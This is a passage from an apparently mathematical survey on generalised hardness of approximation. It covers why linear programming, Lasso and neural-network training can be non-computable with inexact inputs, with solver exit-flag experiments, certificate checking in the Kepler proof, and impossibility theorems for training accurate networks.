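In the second row, the weak breakdown epsilon separates large errors from intermediate ones, and the strong breakdown epsilon separates intermediate errors from small ones. Some classes lack one of these ranges. The kitchen problem has no intermediate range if δ can be any number from −1/2 to 1/2, and no impossible range if 0 is excluded. For basis pursuit with many of the matrices used in imaging, the threshold for polynomial time is comparable to the measurement tolerance η.

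If P equalled NP, thresholds such as 7/8 would disappear, because a polynomial-time algorithm could find the best solution. The thresholds of Bastounis and colleagues would remain, because their impossibility proof holds even for algorithms that can apply any function to the digits they have read, including functions that solve NP-hard problems in a single step.

The new theorems are called "generalised" because they share a pattern with the older ones, but the older ones do not follow from them. The proofs also have little in common. Proving the PCP theorem takes a long and difficult construction that creates a gap between the values of two kinds of problem. The new thresholds come from a gap between the minimisers of nearly identical problems, and an example with two foods is enough to produce one.

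The input classes differ too. The 7/8 ratio applies to all of MAX-3SAT, which computer scientists had defined for other reasons. Bastounis and colleagues choose the classes in their theorem so that the thresholds fall at particular digits. The class of all linear programs has no finite threshold, because a kitchen that needs a million units of protein has an unavoidable error of about 707,000. The theorem proves that all three levels can occur together, even for well-conditioned problems, but it does not determine the threshold for the linear programs in a given application.

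### Why linear programming is still in P

Khachiyan showed, using the ellipsoid method, that linear programming is in P when every input number is rational. This does not conflict with the new theorem, even though the kitchen problem is still impossible with rational inputs. For example, if δ can only be 0, 2⁻ᵏ or −2⁻ᵏ for some whole number k, the threshold is still about 0.71.

The two results differ in how the input is given and how its size is measured. Suppose δ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Khachiyan's method receives δ as a finite string of about 1,000 binary digits, with its end marked. The permitted time grows with the length of the string, so the method can read all of it. With inexact input, an algorithm that has received 1,000 readings of 0 cannot determine whether a later reading will be non-zero. The number δ also counts as a single entry, so the time limit is the same as for δ = 1/2.

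Rounding the input before using Khachiyan's method can lead to a large error. If δ is −2⁻¹⁰⁰, rounding can turn it into 0, which changes the data by less than 10⁻³⁰. The method may then return (1, 0), which is an exact minimiser of the rounded program but is about 1.41 from the true minimiser.

### Comparing the two phenomena

The table summarises the main differences.

| | Ordinary hardness of approximation | Generalised hardness of approximation |
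|---|---|---|
| What must be close to optimal | The value of the solution | The solution itself |
| Input | Exact and finite | Readings of any accuracy, but never exact |
| Unproved assumption | P ≠ NP | None |
| What happens below the threshold error | No polynomial-time algorithm | No time limit, or no algorithm |
| Size of the problem | Must grow | Can stay fixed |
| Reason for the difficulty | Too many possibilities to search | Too little information about the input |

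In the kitchen example, computation is impossible only when the input is inexact and the minimiser itself is required. In MAX-3SAT, the input is exact and only the number of true clauses matters, so trying every choice of true and false for the variables eventually solves the problem. A choice that makes 7/8 of the clauses true counts as a good approximation even if it gives every variable the opposite value from the best choice.

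Randomised algorithms also behave differently. In ordinary hardness of approximation, the usual definition requires a randomised algorithm to succeed with a probability of only 2/3, because repetition can raise this figure. For MAX-3SAT, a user can run the algorithm 20 times, count the true clauses after each run, and keep the best result. The chance that all 20 runs fail is at most (1/3)²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion. In the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues, repetition cannot raise the probability of success above 2/3. The quality of an output is its distance from an unknown minimiser, so the user cannot simply measure it after each run and keep the best result.

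## Can software tell when its answer is wrong?

Users who cannot measure how far an answer is from the unknown minimiser have to rely on what the solver reports. Many solvers return an exit flag, a number that indicates why they stopped. In linprog, MATLAB's linear programming solver, 1 means that the solver converged to a solution, 0 that it ran out of iterations or time, and −2 that it found no point meeting the requirements. According to an example in MathWorks' *linprog* manual, 1 "indicates that the solution is reliable". Bastounis and colleagues obtained badly wrong answers for which the flag was 1. They also proved that, for some classes of problems, no algorithm can compute a flag that is always right, even with access to a correct solution.

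### Wrong answers with a flag of 1

In 2021 they ran linprog on the kitchen problem, in which both foods cost the same and the second contains 1 − δ units of protein per kilogram. They used only positive values of δ, so the one correct answer was to buy 1 kilogram of the first food, written as (1, 0). The table gives the error of each of linprog's three algorithms.

| δ | Dual simplex (default) | Interior point | Older interior point |
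|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹ | 0 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 0 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 0 | 0 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2⁻²⁶ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 2⁻²⁸ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 |

The exit flag was 1 in every run. An error of 1.4 means buying only the second food, and an error of 0.71 means buying half a kilogram of each.

Linprog's tolerances help to explain these results. At the wrong answer, replacing the second food with the first would save only about δ per kilogram. By default, the dual simplex algorithm ignores possible savings below 10⁻⁷, so it can stop at the wrong answer when δ is 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The flag therefore correctly indicates that the cost is nearly as low as possible, but it does not show that the menu is close to the right one. A saving below the tolerance does not always lead to a wrong answer, since the solver was still correct at 2⁻²⁴, or about 6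 × 10⁻⁸.

Linprog has changed since then. An example in MathWorks's current manual runs on HiGHS, an open-source solver. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2021 test on this version. According to HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality*, "optimal" still means optimal within a tolerance, 10⁻⁷ by default. By that standard, buying only the second food would still count as optimal for δ = 2⁻²⁶, whether or not the new solver returns it.

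Similar failures occur in other current software. *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies* (2026) reports "false convergence" in semidefinite programming. It compares results from the solvers CSDP and MOSEK with a conjectured formula for the exact minimum values. High-precision calculations support the formula.

### Lasso with two nearly identical columns

Bastounis and colleagues also tested MATLAB's lasso command, which has no exit flag but can issue a warning. They gave it two explanatory variables that become almost identical as δ shrinks. The data to be explained matched the second variable exactly, so the correct answer used only that variable.

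They ran the command with its default settings, then with the tolerance reduced to 2⁻⁵², and finally with the same tolerance and a limit of 2⁵² iterations.

| δ | Default settings | Strict tolerance | Strict tolerance, 2⁵² iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹ | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2⁻⁷ | Error 0.68 | Correct | Correct |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | Error 1.17 | Error 1.17, warning | Correct after 1,381 seconds |
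| 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻²⁶ | Error 1.17 | Error 1.17, warning | No output in 12 hours |
| 2⁻²⁸ and 2⁻³⁰ | Error 1.17 | Error 1.17 | Error 1.17 |

The default settings never produced a warning. With the strict tolerance, warnings appeared for δ from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻²⁶, but not for the two smallest values of δ.

The running times are long because MATLAB's lasso adjusts one coefficient at a time, so the first variable initially receives almost all the weight. Each later round moves only a share of roughly δ² to the second variable, so the number of rounds grows like 1/δ². Reducing δ from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻²⁰ multiplies the work by about 1,000, which would turn 23 minutes into 16 days.

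When δ = 2⁻²⁸, the correlation between the variables is about 1 − 3δ², which floating-point arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The two variables are then indistinguishable to the solver, which probably explains why it stopped in less than a hundredth of a second without a warning.

### Random data

Bastounis and colleagues used random numbers a₁, …, a_N to check whether such near-ties also occur in examples not designed to contain them. They tested basis pursuit with the solver spgl1 and Lasso with MATLAB. They ran 1,200 trials for each setting and counted an answer as a success if every entry was accurate to two digits.

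With a single equation, basis pursuit has to find the largest of N numbers, like a kitchen looking for the food with the most protein among N foods at the same price. This is harder when the gap between the two largest numbers is smaller. For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gap is 1/(N + 1) on average, so near-ties become common as N grows. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the success rate of spgl1 tends to 0 for uniform distributions. For normal and exponential distributions, success rates also fell over a range of N. In the Lasso tests they should eventually recover, because the correct coefficients shrink towards 0 and even a program that always returns 0 becomes accurate.

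The closest thing to a later rerun is an experiment by Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen (2023), in *When can you trust feature selection?*. They tested only whether MATLAB's lasso could identify which coefficients are not zero, running 500 trials for each of about 1,000 sizes up to N = 10,010. For large N, it did best on exponential data, worse on normal data and worst on uniform data. They also defined a condition number for this task and proved that, as N grows, it stays roughly constant for exponential data, grows like the square root of log N for normal data, and grows like N for uniform data. The typical condition number was larger in the trials where MATLAB failed.

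In these trials the minimiser was unique and the condition number finite with probability 1, so an algorithm that reads enough digits could have found every answer. The experiments show that standard software can fail on simple random data, but not that those particular problems are non-computable. Tests with a single equation also give little evidence of how often near-ties occur in a real application.

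### Why a correct solution may not settle the matter

Suppose a solver for the kitchen problem always returns (1, 0), and the user wants an error of at most 0.1. The solver is right if δ is zero or positive and wrong if δ is negative. A checker that has received only readings of 0 cannot safely stop and report "right", because δ may be a tiny negative number. It cannot report "wrong" either, because δ may be 0.

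Now suppose an oracle gives the checker a correct solution very close to (0, 1). If δ is slightly negative, every correct solution is close to (0, 1), so the solver's answer is wrong. But if δ is 0, both (0, 1) and (1, 0) are correct, and the oracle returned a different minimiser from the solver. The checker has the same two points and the same readings in both cases, so it still cannot tell whether the solver is wrong. If every input had only one minimiser, the distance of 1.4 between the two points would reveal the error.

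A flag that was always correct would make the original problem solvable, because an algorithm could return (1, 0) if the flag was "right" and an estimate of (0, 1/(1 − δ)) otherwise. Computing the flag is therefore strictly harder than finding a solution, since the flag can be used to find a solution but not the other way around.

Bastounis and colleagues prove this for linear programming, basis pursuit and both forms of Lasso. For any number of digits K, they construct a class of inputs on which no algorithm can compute K correct digits in every case. They then consider solvers that always halt and whose outputs are all close to a correct answer for some input in the class. This excludes solvers that return obvious nonsense whenever they fail, which would be easy to detect. For any solver that meets these conditions, no algorithm can determine on all inputs whether the solver's answer is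 correct to K digits, even with an oracle that supplies a solution accurate to more than K digits. The result also holds for inputs that are well-conditioned by the same measures as before.

No randomised checker can guarantee a correct flag with probability above 1/2, which is no better than guessing, even if it is allowed to run for ever sometimes. Allowing this raised the best guarantee for finding a minimiser to 2/3, but only because several answers were correct at the tie, where the flag has just one correct value.

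The theorem applies to particular classes. For linear programming and basis pursuit, Bastounis and colleagues construct other classes in which no algorithm can compute the flag from the input alone, but an algorithm that also receives a correct solution can. The theorem also does not rule out a checker that sometimes gives no verdict. In the kitchen example, a checker can search for the sign of δ as before, and it reaches a verdict unless δ is 0.

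In a companion paper, Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen use this approach for Lasso. Their algorithm finds which coefficients are nonzero and never returns a wrong answer. It runs forever if the condition number is infinite, but otherwise halts in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the logarithm of the condition number. A user with a deadline can stop it early and treat the answer as unknown.

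### Exact solvers and certificates

A reasonable objection is that the linprog failures come from ordinary tolerances and floating-point arithmetic. A computer can store both 2⁻³⁰ and 1 − 2⁻³⁰ exactly, so the input contained enough information to find the right menu, and software that calculates exactly with fractions would have found it.

Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting*, describe a simplex method that can detect when its answer is wrong. It uses fast floating-point arithmetic to propose an answer, then checks it with exact fractions. If the check fails, the method increases its precision or tightens its tolerance and tries again. They prove that it always halts with a correct result if the coefficients are fractions, but they know of no efficient way to calculate in advance how much precision a given problem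 needs.

The check relies on a dual certificate, which proves a lower limit on the cost. In the kitchen problem with a positive δ, a unit of protein costs 1 from the first food and 1/(1 − δ) from the second, which is more than 1. Every menu with one unit of protein therefore costs at least 1. The menu (1, 0) costs exactly 1, so it is a minimiser, and anyone can confirm this without trusting the solver.

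The method can also stop early, once it has proved that the objective value is within a chosen distance of the minimum. Like linprog's tolerance, this stopping rule limits the error in the objective value but not in the minimiser.

The objection is therefore right about the linprog experiment, which shows a weakness in the software, not a limit on all algorithms. The theorem applies when the coefficients are inexact. An exact solver can then certify only the answer to the rounded problem, which may be far from the true minimiser, as with Khachiyan's method. Using more digits can correct a particular case, but the theorem shows that no method of choosing the number of digits gives a correct flag for every input.

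### How linear programs helped to prove Kepler's conjecture

Certificates can also work with inexact coefficients if the answer has some margin. A famous example is the proof of Kepler's conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, but the referees could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led the Flyspeck project to verify a revised proof with proof assistants, which are programs that check every logical step.

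*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) starts by assuming that a denser packing exists. Such a packing would have to contain a special arrangement of at most 15 spheres around a central one. These arrangements fall into a finite number of types, and each type gives a list of inequalities. The team replaced the non-linear expressions with new variables, which turned each list into a linear program. If the linear inequalities contradict each other, no arrangement of that type exists.

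Many of the coefficients are irrational. Hales and colleagues illustrate their method with the inequalities

x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

Rounding each coefficient in the direction that makes the inequality easier to satisfy gives x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6. Multiplying the second by 1.42 and adding the first gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is at most 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Since even the easier inequalities have no solution, the original ones have none either.

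The multipliers, here 1.42 and 1, form the certificate. Flyspeck used an ordinary solver, GLPK, to propose them. Another program adjusted them so that the variables cancelled exactly, and the proof assistant checked the sums with whole numbers, so the proof did not depend on GLPK or its exit flag being correct. For about half of the types, the rounded and simplified inequalities still had a solution, so the team split those types into smaller cases until each case led to a contradiction. This produced 43,078 linear programs, which a computer could check in about 15 hours. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, which concerns a related problem about sphere packings, also uses certificates for its several hundred linear programs.

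These programs belong to a type of problem that no algorithm can solve in general, which seems paradoxical. Bastounis and colleagues ask whether a linear program has a solution whose objective value, rounded down to K decimal places, is at most M. They describe the Kepler calculations as questions of this form with K = 6. For every K, there is a class of inputs on which no algorithm can always answer correctly, and no randomised algorithm can guarantee a correct answer with probability above 1/2. The problem is not even in Σ₁, so no sequence of algorithms can converge to the right answer on every input without ever giving a false "yes".

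But a proof needs only the particular answers it uses. To show that a list of inequalities is contradictory, a program can round the coefficients to one digit, then two, then three, and look each time for multipliers that prove the contradiction. If the variables are bounded, as they were in Flyspeck, a contradictory list stays contradictory under small enough changes to its coefficients, so the search eventually succeeds. A finding of contradiction is then final, which is a Σ₁ guarantee. If the inequalities have a solution, the search runs forever without producing a false proof.

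The margin is essential. In the example, the upper limit of 4.83 is well below 5, so two decimal places are enough. If the two limits differed by only 10⁻³⁰, the program would need about 30 digits. If they were equal, x = 5 might be a solution, and no number of digits could confirm that they were equal. Bastounis and colleagues make the same distinction for objective values, where the problem is in Σ₁ if the question is whether a solution has a value less than M, instead of at most M. All the linear programs in the Kepler proof satisfied this stricter condition, and a computer could solve them quickly.

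The general theory did not guarantee this outcome, since Bastounis and colleagues point out that Kepler's conjecture could have been true even if the calculations had run for ever or taken 10⁸⁰ years. They also interpret their exit-flag theorem as a limit on proof checkers, but that limit applies to checkers that must assess every answer from inexact data. Flyspeck's proof assistant had an easier task, because it received a complete certificate in whole numbers and only had to check the arithmetic.

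## Which neural networks exist but cannot be computed by training?

The jumps that cause errors in solvers can also cause errors in neural network training. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved that for some classes of data an accurate network always exists, but no training algorithm reaches the required accuracy on every dataset in the class. Later theorems extend this result to a fixed measurement device, to gradient descent and to networks that estimate their own uncertainty.

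### Networks that imitate a solver

An MRI scanner records measurements y = Ax + e of an image x, where A is a matrix that describes the scanner and e is noise. To shorten the scan, it takes fewer measurements (m) than the image has pixels (N), so many images fit the same data. A common remedy is to choose one with few non-zero entries, usually after a change of coordinates.

Colbrook and colleagues study three ways of doing this. Two, basis pursuit and Lasso, also appear in the extended Smale's 9th problem. The third, square-root Lasso, minimises λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂, whereas Lasso squares the second term. A solver needs many steps for each new image, but a trained network could produce the minimiser in a single pass.

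A dataset here consists of a matrix A and finitely many measurement vectors y₁, …, y_R. The training algorithm never receives these exactly. For any sample k and any whole number n, it can request three things:

- an approximation of the vector yₖ with an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ
- an approximation Aₙ of the matrix, with an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ
- a label, which is the answer that the network should learn to give for this sample

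Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for every such dataset, some network returns an exact minimiser for each of the R vectors. This follows from universal approximation. In one dimension, for example, the zigzag network described earlier passes exactly through any finite set of points. The theorem does not restrict the network's output on other inputs, so a network that has memorised the R answers satisfies it.

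### Where the labels come from

The label for accuracy n is within 2⁻ⁿ of a minimiser for the approximated matrix and measurements, but it need not be close to a minimiser for the true ones. In the kitchen problem, suppose δ is −2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the right answer is very close to (0, 1). If the first 99 approximations replace δ with a tiny positive number, the first 99 labels are all (1, 0). Each label is correct for its approximated problem but about 1.41 away from the answer to the real one.

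The impossibility result depends on taking the labels from the approximated problems. If the labels approached the true minimisers, an algorithm could request one within the required accuracy and build a network that returns it. The network only has to be right on the samples in the dataset, so training would be easy. Labels from the approximated problems give the algorithm only what it could already work out from the approximated matrix and measurements.

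This is a reasonable model of a laboratory that trains a network to copy a slow solver, because the solver also works with a rounded matrix. It fits poorly when a hospital pairs each quick scan with a complete scan of the same patient. The complete scan supplies a label that does not depend on the rounding of A, so the theorem as it stands does not apply there.

### K digits, K − 1 digits and K − 2 digits

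Theorem 2 has the same three levels as the theorem on the extended Smale's 9th problem, with training data in place of running time. For any whole numbers K above 2 and L from 1 upwards, and any image size N larger than m, Colbrook and colleagues construct an infinite class of datasets with these properties:

- No algorithm can guarantee a network with K correct digits, even on a single sample of each dataset. No randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 1/2.
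- Some algorithm always produces a network with K − 1 correct digits, but no fixed amount of training data is enough for the whole class.
- Some algorithm always produces a network with K − 2 correct digits from L pieces of training data, even if L is 1.

Several standard condition numbers are at most 1 for the whole class. As before, K digits means an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ.

Randomness helps even less at K − 1 digits than it does at K. For any limit M on the amount of training data, any probability p below (N − m)/(N − m + 1) and any randomised algorithm, there is a dataset on which the algorithm fails to reach K − 1 digits or exceeds the limit with a probability greater than p. The formula arises because any of N − m + 1 entries of the image could be the non-zero one, and an algorithm can only guess which until it has enough data to tell them apart. With N = 20 pixels and m = 19 measurements,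 there are two such entries, so p can be anything below 1/2. If the image has 100 more pixels than there are measurements, p can be 0.99.

This theorem probably explains the figure in Hansen's 2021 talk abstract, where 10⁸⁰ data points were needed for a success rate of 1 per cent. The limit M can be any number, including 10⁸⁰, and a failure rate above 99 per cent leaves a success rate below 1 per cent. An extra "data point" in this theorem is another approximation of the same dataset, not another patient, so the theorem gives no estimate of how many scans a hospital should collect.

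The appendix to an earlier version, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021), contains the proof, which uses the tie from the kitchen problem. In the basic case, the matrix has a single row of nearly equal numbers, and the dataset contains only one measurement, y = 1. The network only has to return one correct vector for this input. The argument does not depend on layers, weights or gradient descent, and it applies equally to a program that returns the vector directly.

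The correct vectors are also tiny. In the group of datasets that makes K digits impossible, their length is at most about 2.1 × 10⁻ᴷ, and in the group that makes K − 1 digits slow, the bound is ten times that. A network that always outputs 0 therefore achieves K − 2 digits on the whole class without any training.

### A test with two kinds of network

Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two kinds of network, LISTA (learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) and their own design, FIRENET. LISTA's layers imitate the steps of a sparse solver, and its weights are learned from examples. They trained it on 8,000 samples for square-root Lasso, with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. They derived FIRENET from an optimisation method.

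They gave both networks data with n = 10, 20 and 30, so the error in the matrix fell from about one thousandth to about one billionth. The networks' errors hardly changed, and the table gives them for n = 30.

| K | Error allowed for K digits | LISTA | FIRENET | Error allowed for K − 1 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 | 0.00001 |

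In every case, both networks achieved K − 1 digits of accuracy but not K, as the theorem predicts for this type of input. The appendix shows that the error comes from the training labels. For K = 1, one of two particular unknowns among the 20 should be about 0.21 and the other 0. Colbrook and colleagues chose the true matrix so that the first unknown has the larger value, and the approximated matrix so that the second does. All 8,000 labels therefore have the two values swapped, which puts them 0.30 from the truth. LISTA's error was also 0.30, which means that it learned its labels almost perfectly.

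The true matrix also changed with n, moving closer to the tie as the precision increased so that the approximation still fell on the wrong side. Data with n = 30 would have identified the winner for the matrix used at n = 10. The three tests therefore show that for each level of precision there is a problem it cannot solve, not that one problem remains unsolvable as the data improve.

No training method could have guaranteed one digit of accuracy here. The best guarantee comes from choosing the midpoint between the two candidates, which is 0.15 from each. The experiment correctly illustrates the theorem, but its outcome followed from how the data were made, so it is not evidence that ordinary training data contain such ties.

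### Keeping the measurement matrix fixed

In Theorem 2 the tie is in the matrix A, but a scanner may have one known matrix, which its engineers can compute to as many digits as they like. Gazdag and Hansen give a more general result that starts from any underdetermined linear problem, meaning one with too few measurements to determine the unknowns. The only exception is the trivial case in which every measurement is 0.

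For each such problem, they show that there can be an optimal network that an algorithm can compute to within any error above some positive threshold ε₀. No algorithm can get the error below ε₀, whatever its computing power, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability better than 1/2. In other cases, a stable optimal network exists, but any attempt to compute it with an error below ε₀ produces an unstable network.

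This result covers every non-trivial scanner of this kind, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the barrier by choosing a different matrix. But it shows only that the barrier can occur for each matrix. Whether it occurs in a particular hospital depends on the training data and on what counts as optimal.

### Networks that report their own uncertainty

To indicate when a network may be wrong, Luis Oala and co-workers proposed training two more networks around it. For every input, the lower network gives a value below the original network's output for each pixel, and the upper network gives a value above it. A wide interval between these values indicates that the original output may be wrong. Training penalises true pixel values that fall outside the interval and, with a small weight β, the interval's width.

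Computing the best pair of interval networks can also be impossible. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels, and the training set contains the images (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Both have the measurement 0.2, so any network gives them the same output, and the best interval for each pixel runs from roughly 0 to 0.2. If the second image is instead (0, 0.2 + 2⁻¹⁰⁰), the two measurements differ. A network with steep enough slopes can then give the right image for each, so the best intervals have a width of 0. An algorithm that has read only 90 binary digits of each number cannot determine which training set it has.

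It can therefore report no uncertainty when two different images fit the measurement, or report a wide interval when only one does. The user has no general way to tell which error has occurred. A saboteur could also greatly change the intervals by making an arbitrarily small change to the training set.

The theorem behind this holds for every nonzero matrix that leaves some part of the image undetermined, and for images of length less than 1. For suitable classes of training sets, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain level, which can be almost 1/16, and no randomised algorithm can get below that level with a probability above 1/2. Both limits hold even though the algorithm receives the original network, already trained as well as possible.

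These labels, unlike those in Theorem 2, approximate the true images, so the result does not depend on a solver producing misleading answers. It requires networks that can exactly fit any training set of the given size, however close together two of its measurements are. Ordinary networks of fixed depth can do this if their weights can be arbitrarily large. If the designer limits how steep the network can be, two measurements that differ by 2⁻¹⁰⁰ must get nearly the same output. This removes this particular jump but sometimes makes the interval wider than necessary.

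### Gradient descent and the choice of a starting point

Unlike the theorems so far, the analysis by Wind and colleagues follows gradient descent step by step. It covers diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse completely. Such a network multiplies each input by a coefficient ψᵢ and adds the results. Two non-negative weights determine each coefficient through ψᵢ = uᵢᵖ − vᵢᵖ, where p is at least 2 and corresponds to depth. All weights start at the same small number α.

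With more coefficients than training examples, infinitely many networks fit the data exactly. Researchers already knew that, as α shrinks, gradient descent tends towards a solution for which ‖ψ‖₁ is nearly as small as possible. It therefore favours sparse solutions, although the loss measures only the fit. This is an example of implicit regularisation, which many researchers think partly explains why large networks work well on new data.

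But a nearly minimal value of ‖ψ‖₁ does not imply that ψ is close to a minimiser. Wind and colleagues prove that, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps that continues for ever, the coefficients do approach a particular minimiser of basis pursuit as α goes to 0. If there are several minimisers, p determines which one. For p = 2 it is the one with the largest entropy −Σ|zᵢ| ln|zᵢ|, which favours spreading the total over many entries.

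The kitchen problem shows how small α may have to be. Let the only training example have the input (1, 1 − δ) and the target 1, with δ = 0.001, so that the sparse answer is (1, 0). For p = 2, one can solve the equations of gradient descent almost exactly, and the two coefficients end up in the ratio

ψ₂/ψ₁ ≈ (α²/ψ₁)^δ.

If α is 10⁻¹⁰, this gives about (0.51, 0.49). The network fits its training example perfectly, and ‖ψ‖₁ is within 0.0005 of the minimum, but the coefficients are a distance of 0.69 from the minimiser. For ψ₂ to fall to 1 per cent of ψ₁, α would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number the usual floating-point format can store.

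Greater depth makes this much less extreme. For p = 3, the second coefficient is roughly (α/δ)³ once α is well below δ, so a starting value of 10⁻⁴ is enough to reduce the error to about 0.001. This agrees with the general result that the error is at most a constant times αᵖ for p > 2. Earlier bounds, on only the value of ‖ψ‖₁, had the weaker rate αᵖ⁻² for p ≥ 3, and the rate 1/log(1/α) for p = 2.

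Wind and colleagues use generalised hardness of approximation to prove that the constant must depend on the training inputs. If one constant worked for all datasets, an algorithm could calculate how small α must be for a requested error. It could then follow gradient descent from that starting point and solve basis pursuit to any accuracy, which is impossible. In the example, α must be small compared with δ even for p = 3, and an algorithm that has read only zeros cannot determine how small δ is.

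So for every dataset of this type, gradient descent approaches a sparse solution in the limit, but there is no general rule for determining when α is small enough. This is a problem for someone who uses these networks to find out which few variables matter, but not for someone who only wants a good fit to the training data, because the network above has a training error of 0 for every α.

### Training to a nearly minimal cost

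In practice, a network whose cost is close to the minimum is enough, so training need not find the exact minimiser of the cost function. In the published version of their work on adversarial attacks, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) consider training a network to classify inputs. They show that, for some classes of training data, there are networks that nearly minimise a standard cost function, but no algorithm can compute one for every training set.

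Accepting more answers makes the task easier, so this result is stronger than one about exact minimisers. It holds because accepting every nearly optimal network does not always remove the jump. If the acceptable answers for two nearly identical inputs are far apart, both sets can grow a little and still not overlap.

Of the results in this section, this theorem comes closest to what engineers ask of training. Any network with nearly minimal cost would be an acceptable answer, so for every algorithm there must be a training set in the class on which its network's cost is not close to the minimum. However, the algorithm receives the training inputs only approximately, and it has to succeed on every training set in the class, which Bastounis and colleagues chose for this theorem.

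Older results on the difficulty of training differ in that they concern computing time. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each outputting only 0 or 1, can classify a given list of examples correctly. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that finding real-valued weights with a total error below a threshold is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. Algorithms can always decide this, given enough time.

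Doron-Arad's *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* studies a version of training in which each weight has to come from a finite list. An algorithm can try every combination, so with exact data this training is slow in the worst case but not impossible. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cautions that Blum and Rivest's theorem is a worst-case result and does not make every practical case of training hard. The same is true of the newer theorems.

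### Would something other than a neural network do better?

The proof of Theorem 2 uses no special property of networks, which suggests that other methods face the same barrier. *Which neural networks can be computed by an algorithm?* (Thesing and Hansen, 2023) makes this precise for learning functions from samples. In this setting, an algorithm can request the value of an unknown function at points on a grid, to any accuracy, and must then predict the value at any other point.

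Suppose some algorithm can predict the values of every function in a family from samples, with an error below ε. It may use any technique, such as a look-up table or a polynomial. Thesing and Hansen prove that another algorithm can then use the same kind of samples to compute a neural network with an error of at most 12ε for every function in the family. Conversely, anyone who has computed an accurate network can use it to predict values. The best guaranteed accuracy with networks is therefore within a factor of 12 of the best with any method. Thesing and Hansen leave open whether the factor could be 1.

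If continuous functions in the family can vary arbitrarily fast between grid points, no algorithm can predict them, although an accurate network exists for each. Limiting how fast they vary makes the problem computable, but the number of samples may be enormous. If the functions change by at most 1 per unit of distance and the permitted error is 0.1, Thesing and Hansen's bound requires 10 samples for one variable and 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for ten. An image has far more than ten variables, so a practical method must use more specific knowledge about images.

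### What if only the average error matters?

Engineers usually judge a network by its average error on test data. The impossibility theorems concern guarantees for every dataset in a class, which is a very different standard.

Suppose that δ in the kitchen problem is equally likely to be anywhere from −1/2 to 1/2. An algorithm reads δ once, to within 2⁻²⁰, and chooses whichever food appears cheaper. It can choose wrongly only if δ is within 2⁻²⁰ of 0, which has a probability of about two in a million. Its average error is therefore below 0.000004, even though no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 0.70 for every δ.

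This holds for any fixed distribution, not only the uniform one. The probability that δ is nonzero but within 2⁻ⁿ of 0 tends to 0 as n grows, and if δ is exactly 0, both choices are right. So for every distribution and every ε > 0, some algorithm has an average error below ε. The same reasoning applies to the class in Theorem 2, where the algorithm can pick the entry that appears to win. However, no single n works for all distributions, because under some distributions δ is always either 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ or −2⁻ⁿ⁻¹.

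This is compatible with a remark by Colbrook and colleagues that no computable probability distribution on the training data would make K digits possible. Their distribution is over the approximations that an algorithm receives for a dataset. Drawing those at random is one way for an algorithm to use randomness, and the theorem already covers randomised algorithms. The kitchen example instead averages over the datasets themselves, among which near-ties are rare.

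However, averaging the error over the samples within one dataset does not help, because on the datasets where an algorithm fails in Theorem 2, its network can have an error above 10⁻ᴷ on every sample.

A low average distance from the minimisers would not guarantee good images. If a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels and the result is 1, the true image might be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.3, 0.7), and basis pursuit treats all three as equally good. An algorithm could therefore return an exact minimiser every time and still be far from the patient's actual image. It could also choose the wrong side of a near-tie and be close to the actual image. The theorems concern distance from the minimiser, which is a good substitute for distance from the true image only under further conditions on the scanner and the images.

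Proving that a low average error is unattainable requires a different kind of argument. In *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) study algorithms that receive labelled examples from a probability distribution. Such an algorithm can fail because no function of the permitted type fits the labels, or because it does not find one that does. They identify a single property of a learning problem that causes the first failure in linear models and shallow networks and the second in gradient descent.

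One application is to parity functions. The input is a string of random bits, and the label states whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. A guess with even one wrong position agrees with the labels exactly half the time, so gradient descent cannot use the average error to improve the guess step by step. However, if the labels contain no errors, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and an algorithm that solves these equations quickly finds the secret positions.

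## Do the theorems explain the instability of real networks?

A neural network can be accurate on average and still give a wrong answer after a tiny change to its input. Bastounis and colleagues present one of their theorems as an explanation. The theorem describes a real mechanism, but it applies only with far more data than anyone has for a deep network. Simpler explanations account for more of the observed failures.

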